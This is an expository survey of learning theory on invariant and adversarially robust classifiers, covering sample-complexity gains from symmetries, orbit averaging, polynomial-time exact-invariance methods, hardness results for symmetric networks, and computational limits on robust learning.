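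Some of their theorems limit the average error on natural inputs, while others limit the error under an attacker's worst change. The two errors are equal for an exactly invariant classifier, because the attacker's changes alter neither its answer nor the true class, but they can differ greatly for a classifier that is only roughly invariant.

### How many labelled examples an invariance saves

Learning theory measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3 because they can divide some set of three points in a plane in every possible way, but no set of four. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary training reaches an error of ε with roughly V/ε examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

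Shao and colleagues count orbits instead of inputs. Their first measure, V_ao, is the largest number of inputs from different orbits that the family can label in every possible way. The second, V_o, is the same count using only classifiers that are invariant on those orbits. V_o is never larger than V_ao, which is never larger than V. Suppose a family can assign any combination of labels to 1,000 upright pictures and all their rotations by multiples of 10 degrees. V is then 36,000 for these pictures, while V_ao and V_o are both 1,000.

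They distinguish three settings. In the first, some classifier in the family correctly classifies all natural inputs and all their transformed copies. In the second, some classifier in the family correctly classifies all natural inputs but may fail on transformed copies that never occur naturally, such as upside-down cars. In the third, no classifier in the family is perfect even on natural inputs.

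| Setting | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Best possible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier is right on inputs and copies | V/ε | V_ao/ε | V_o/ε |
| A classifier is right on natural inputs only | V/ε | Can exceed V/ε | V_ao/ε |

The best possible method in the third setting needs about V_ao/ε² examples.

In the first setting, augmentation helps because one label determines the label of every input in its orbit. Shao and colleagues show this by taking k inputs that the family can label in every possible way and dividing them at random into two orbits. A learner that is given the orbits needs one label from each, but without them it can only guess the labels it has not seen.

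But augmentation applies the invariance only to the training examples, not to the input being classified. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100 and their negatives, and changing the sign keeps the class. Every classifier in the family puts exactly 50 of the positive numbers in class 1 and everything else in class 0. The natural inputs are 50 positive numbers, all of class 0. After seeing 20 of them, the learner has to return a classifier that puts 50 of the 80 unseen positive numbers in class 1. On average, these include about 19 of the 30 unseen natural inputs, so the error is about 38%. Augmentation doesn't reduce this error, because it only adds negative numbers of class 0, which every classifier in the family already gets right.

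A better learner uses the fact that no classifier in the family puts both 7 and −7 in class 1. Since the two must have the same class, both belong in class 0, and the learner needs no labelled examples. The optimal method of Shao and colleagues generalises this reasoning. For each new input, it lists the ways invariant classifiers could label that input together with the training data, and derives its answer from the list. Its answers need not match any single classifier in the family, which makes it an improper learner. A proper learner always returns a member of the family.

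In the second setting, augmentation can do harm even though the invariance holds. Suppose the natural data are photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, and swapping the background doesn't change the class. The family has only two classifiers, which use only the background and give opposite answers. Ordinary training can choose the right one from a single labelled photograph. After augmentation, each bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so each classifier is right exactly half the time and the training data give no basis for choosing between them. The best learner for this setting has to keep track of which examples are originals.

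This harm is to accuracy on natural photographs. Against an attacker who can swap the background, the classifier that ordinary training picks is wrong every time. In that setting, the tie in the augmented data is a useful sign that the family contains no robust classifier.

### The exact gain for smooth functions

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the saving for kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to numerical labels. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a smooth, closed space M and that the true function is invariant to a group G. The mean squared error, not counting the noise in the labels, is then proportional to

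(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, and s is the number of derivatives the true function has. M/G is the space formed by merging each orbit into a single point, with volume vol(M/G) and dimension d. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

A finite group with |G| elements divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. For quarter-turns, |G| = 4, so 1,000 labelled pictures have the same effect as 4,000 without the invariance. If s = d, the exponent is ⅔, so the error falls by a factor of 4^⅔, or about 2.5.

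| Input | Changes that keep the label | Value of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 picture | Shifts that wrap around the edges | 784,000 |
| List of 10 vectors | Flipping the sign of any of them | 1,024,000 |
| Set of 10 items | Any reordering | About 3.6 billion |

An infinite group can also reduce the dimension. Ten points in space have 30 coordinates, but if shifting or rotating all the points together doesn't change the label, the effective dimension is 24.

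Bietti, Venturi and Bruna had already studied finite groups on spheres in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), and found that the gain approaches its full value, |G|, only as the number of examples grows. With few examples, a learner can fit only simple functions, and an invariance removes a smaller share of these. For example, a linear function of ten numbers has 11 coefficients, while one that ignores their order has only two, a constant and a weight for the sum. The error of an ordinary least-squares fit is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients, so the saving for linear functions is about 5.5-fold.

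| Highest degree of the polynomial | Coefficients | Coefficients if order does not matter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 66 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 19 | 158 |

The ratio keeps rising with the degree, but it is still very far from 3.6 million at degree 5.

### Averaging over an orbit

Orbit averaging, also called group averaging, makes any function f exactly invariant:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

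Applying a change from the group to x only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the result stays the same. Ten interchangeable inputs have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. If f is evaluated once per ordering and each evaluation takes a millisecond, one prediction takes about an hour. With 20 inputs, a prediction would take about 77 million years.

Training has the same problem. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, note that averaging a kernel takes on the order of n²|G| steps for n examples, and that full augmentation produces n|G| examples. For 1,000 examples with ten interchangeable inputs, that is 3.6 trillion steps or 3.6 billion examples. Averaging over 1,000 random orderings takes far fewer steps, but the result is only approximately invariant, so an attacker could search for an ordering that pushes the score across the boundary.

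Sorting the ten numbers takes only a few dozen steps and gives all orderings the same canonical form. However, a canonical form can jump, changing a lot when the input changes only slightly. Suppose the items are points in a plane, sorted by their first coordinate, and two of them are (1.00, 5) and (1.01, 9). Raising the first coordinate of the first point by 0.02 swaps their places in the list the classifier receives. Soleymani and colleagues rule out canonical forms for kernel regression because such jumps are often unavoidable and conflict with the smoothness the method requires.

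### Exact invariance in polynomial time

Their alternative checks a few changes instead of going through the whole group. If a function is invariant to two changes, it is also invariant to doing one after the other. Swapping the first two items and moving every item one place along are enough to produce all 3,628,800 orderings of ten items, so checking those two changes covers them all. For any finite group G, at most log₂|G| changes are enough.

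The method writes the unknown function as a sum of fixed basis functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which resemble waves of increasing frequency. It estimates the coefficient of each from the data:

f̃_ℓ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ φ_ℓ(xᵢ)

A change g in the group turns each basis function into a mixture of others with the same frequency, so it acts on the list of coefficients f as a matrix D(g). Invariance then means that f satisfies the linear equations D(g)f = f for each of the few changes that generate the group. The last step solves a convex quadratic programme to find the coefficients that satisfy these equations and are as close as possible to the estimates.

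Suppose a linear function of three interchangeable numbers has estimated weights 2, 3 and 7. Invariance under the two generating changes requires all three weights to be equal, and the closest equal weights are 4, 4 and 4. Averaging over all six orderings gives the same result.

The method keeps only the n^(1/(1+α)) basis functions with the lowest frequencies, where α = 2s/d. Its running time is on the order of

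(log₂|G|)³ · n^(3/(1+α)) + n^((2+α)/(1+α))

With 1,000 examples, ten interchangeable inputs and s = d, this is about 10 million steps, compared with 3.6 trillion for averaging the kernel.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The true function must have more than d/2 derivatives, which means more than 392 for a picture with 784 pixels, and the inputs must be spread fairly evenly over the space. The running time does not include evaluating the basis functions or working out how the group mixes them. The error bound is the same as for learning without any invariance, so the method makes the result exactly invariant without losing accuracy, but the theorem does not guarantee the saving in data that Tahmasebi and Jegelka calculated.

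Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, extended the method to infinite groups such as all rotations, which may have no finite list of generating changes. The algorithm draws random changes from the group and keeps one only if its equations rule out some function that is still allowed. Each change it keeps removes at least one dimension from the space of allowed functions, so with r basis functions it keeps at most r changes. After a number of draws that grows roughly with r², the equations very probably enforce invariance to the whole group.

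When the family has a fixed, finite number of basis functions, the 2026 method also achieves the full saving in data. Its error is proportional to the number of independent invariant functions divided by n, which is the best possible rate. Tahmasebi and Jegelka studied much larger families of smooth functions, for which it is still unknown whether any polynomial-time method can reach the best rate. The known method for reaching it averages over the entire group.

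The 2026 paper also considers a designer who does not know which changes keep the label. The designer knows only a finite group of changes, of which the true invariances form a part that is not too small. The algorithm draws random changes from the group, fits the function with and without invariance to each one, and compares the errors on held-out data. It keeps a change if imposing the invariance does not noticeably increase the error. In principle, this test would reject the half-turn that makes a 6 into a 9. The guarantee assumes that the true function is typical of those with its invariances, because a function that is almost invariant to another change could mislead the test.

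### Networks that remain hard to train

These results concern functions that are linear in their coefficients. For neural networks, Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that a built-in symmetry does not make training easy in the worst case.

They use the statistical query model, in which a learner can query the average of some quantity over the data but has no access to individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent fits this model because each gradient is an average over examples. If a task requires exponentially many queries, gradient descent cannot learn it in a reasonable time.

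For functions of n bits that are invariant to a group, the number of queries is at least

τ² · 2ⁿ / (2|G|)

An invariance can therefore lower this bound by at most a factor of |G|. How much that helps depends on how many orbits remain.

| Input | Changes that keep the label | Number of inputs | Number of orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | Any reordering | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 20 bits | Cyclic shifts | 1,048,576 | 52,488 |
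| Directed graph with 20 nodes | Renumbering the nodes | About 10¹²⁰ | More than 10¹⁰² |

If any reordering is allowed, only the number of ones matters, so the task is easy. For graphs, ignoring how the vertices are numbered reduces the number of cases by a factor of about 10¹⁸, but this still leaves far too many orbits.

The hardness persists even for small networks. A graph neural network's output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Kiani and colleagues constructed tasks that a small graph network can represent but that take exponentially many queries to learn. In one of them, the answer depends on whether the number of nodes with certain degrees (numbers of connections) is odd or even. Adding a single connection can reverse the answer, so averages over many graphs contain almost no information about which degrees count. In an experiment with 225 graphs of 15 nodes, a larger graph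 network could not fit even its training data.

They proved similar results for convolutional networks and for networks that sort their input first, but only for a narrower class of queries, which includes gradient descent with a squared loss. Sorting achieves invariance with little computation, but the function of the sorted list can still be hard to learn. They also showed that deciding whether a certain type of graph network can fit a given share of a training set is NP-hard.

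These results are consistent with the polynomial-time method. Its running time is polynomial for a given number of examples, but its error bound assumes a very smooth function. The constant in the bound grows with the function's roughness, and a function that flips whenever one connection changes is extremely rough. Kiani and colleagues instead ask how long it takes to reach a small error on every function that a small network can represent. They conclude that guarantees for networks need further assumptions besides symmetry. They also found an exception in invariant polynomials with few terms, which another algorithm can learn efficiently even though gradient descent with a squared loss cannot.

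### Learning against the attacker's worst choice

Much of the theory so far assumes that the transformations form a group. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) allow any set of transformations and measure robust error, the probability that some permitted transformation makes the classifier err on a new input. They prove that any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any such set, but the learner may have to be improper, meaning that it outputs a classifier outside the family.

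Their counterexample for proper learners is a family with a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose there are 30 inputs, all of the same class, and each classifier errs on some altered version of exactly ten of them. No two classifiers fail on the same altered version. The natural data come from 20 of the inputs, and one classifier is robust on all 20. After seeing ten of these, a proper learner can reject every classifier that fails on an altered version of any of them. Each remaining classifier has its ten vulnerable inputs among the 20 unseen ones, half of which occur naturally. Whichever one the learner picks, the attacker can on average defeat it on five of the 20 natural inputs.

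More examples would solve this small case, but a learner with more examples would still fail on a larger family of the same kind. Combining infinitely many of these families gives a single family that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

In the case with 30 inputs, a majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because at most one of the three misclassifies any given altered version. The general method of Montasser and colleagues also uses a vote. It finds classifiers that are robust on small subsets of the training data, giving more weight to the altered examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines them. Minimising the worst-case loss over a single family, as FDROP does, is a proper method, so it has no such guarantee in general.

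The number of examples may grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For linear classifiers, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of features. If the attacker can choose from at most k changed versions of each input, another version of the bound grows roughly with log k, whereas an earlier bound grew with k log k. If k is 17 trillion, the number of ways to misspell ten words out of 100, its natural logarithm is only about 30. These bounds apply to the number of examples, not to computing time, and the method still needs a routine that finds a robust classifier for each subset.

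A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust, and one example is enough to choose that answer, even if the full family of classifiers has an infinite VC dimension.

### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

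- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They give evidence against the second. Suppose that one of N candidate classifiers has a robust error of at most δ. A learner that simply picks the candidate with the lowest robust error on the training data will then probably have a robust error of at most δ + δ′ if the number of examples is on the order of

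(δ + δ′) · ln N / δ′²

With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, δ = 1% and δ′ = 4%, this is about 2,200 examples, ignoring the constant factor. But trying all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates is impossible, and the theorem does not establish whether a feasible search exists.

Robust learning can still require more data than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a task from Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness to pixel noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is on the order of 100 examples.

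The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues shows that the third reason is possible. They constructed a task with d features that a simple linear classifier can learn quickly, but not robustly. A polynomial number of examples contains enough information to identify a classifier that withstands large changes. Yet any learner that uses statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to find one that withstands even small changes. This holds even if the error allowed in each answer shrinks exponentially as d grows.

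The construction hides the robust difference between the classes in a few randomly chosen directions. Along these directions the classes are well separated, but many of their averages match. In a simple one-dimensional case, one class takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the other takes −√2, 0 and √2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no skew, but no point of one class is closer than 0.41 to a point of the other. A learner that knows the direction can separate the classes easily, but one that has to find it among thousands of dimensions by measuring averages gets almost no information about where it lies.

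The statistical query model leaves out some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removes this limitation by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption instead. Its task also has a solution that withstands larger changes, about as large as the inputs themselves. Both papers prove that computation can be the obstacle, but only for artificial tasks, not for photographs or malware.

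For some exact invariances, converting inputs to a canonical form avoids the extra difficulty of robust learning. For example, if an attacker can only reorder a list of ten numbers, sorting the list first makes robust learning no harder than ordinary learning on sorted lists. Pixel noise has no useful canonical form, because a series of small changes can turn any picture into any other.
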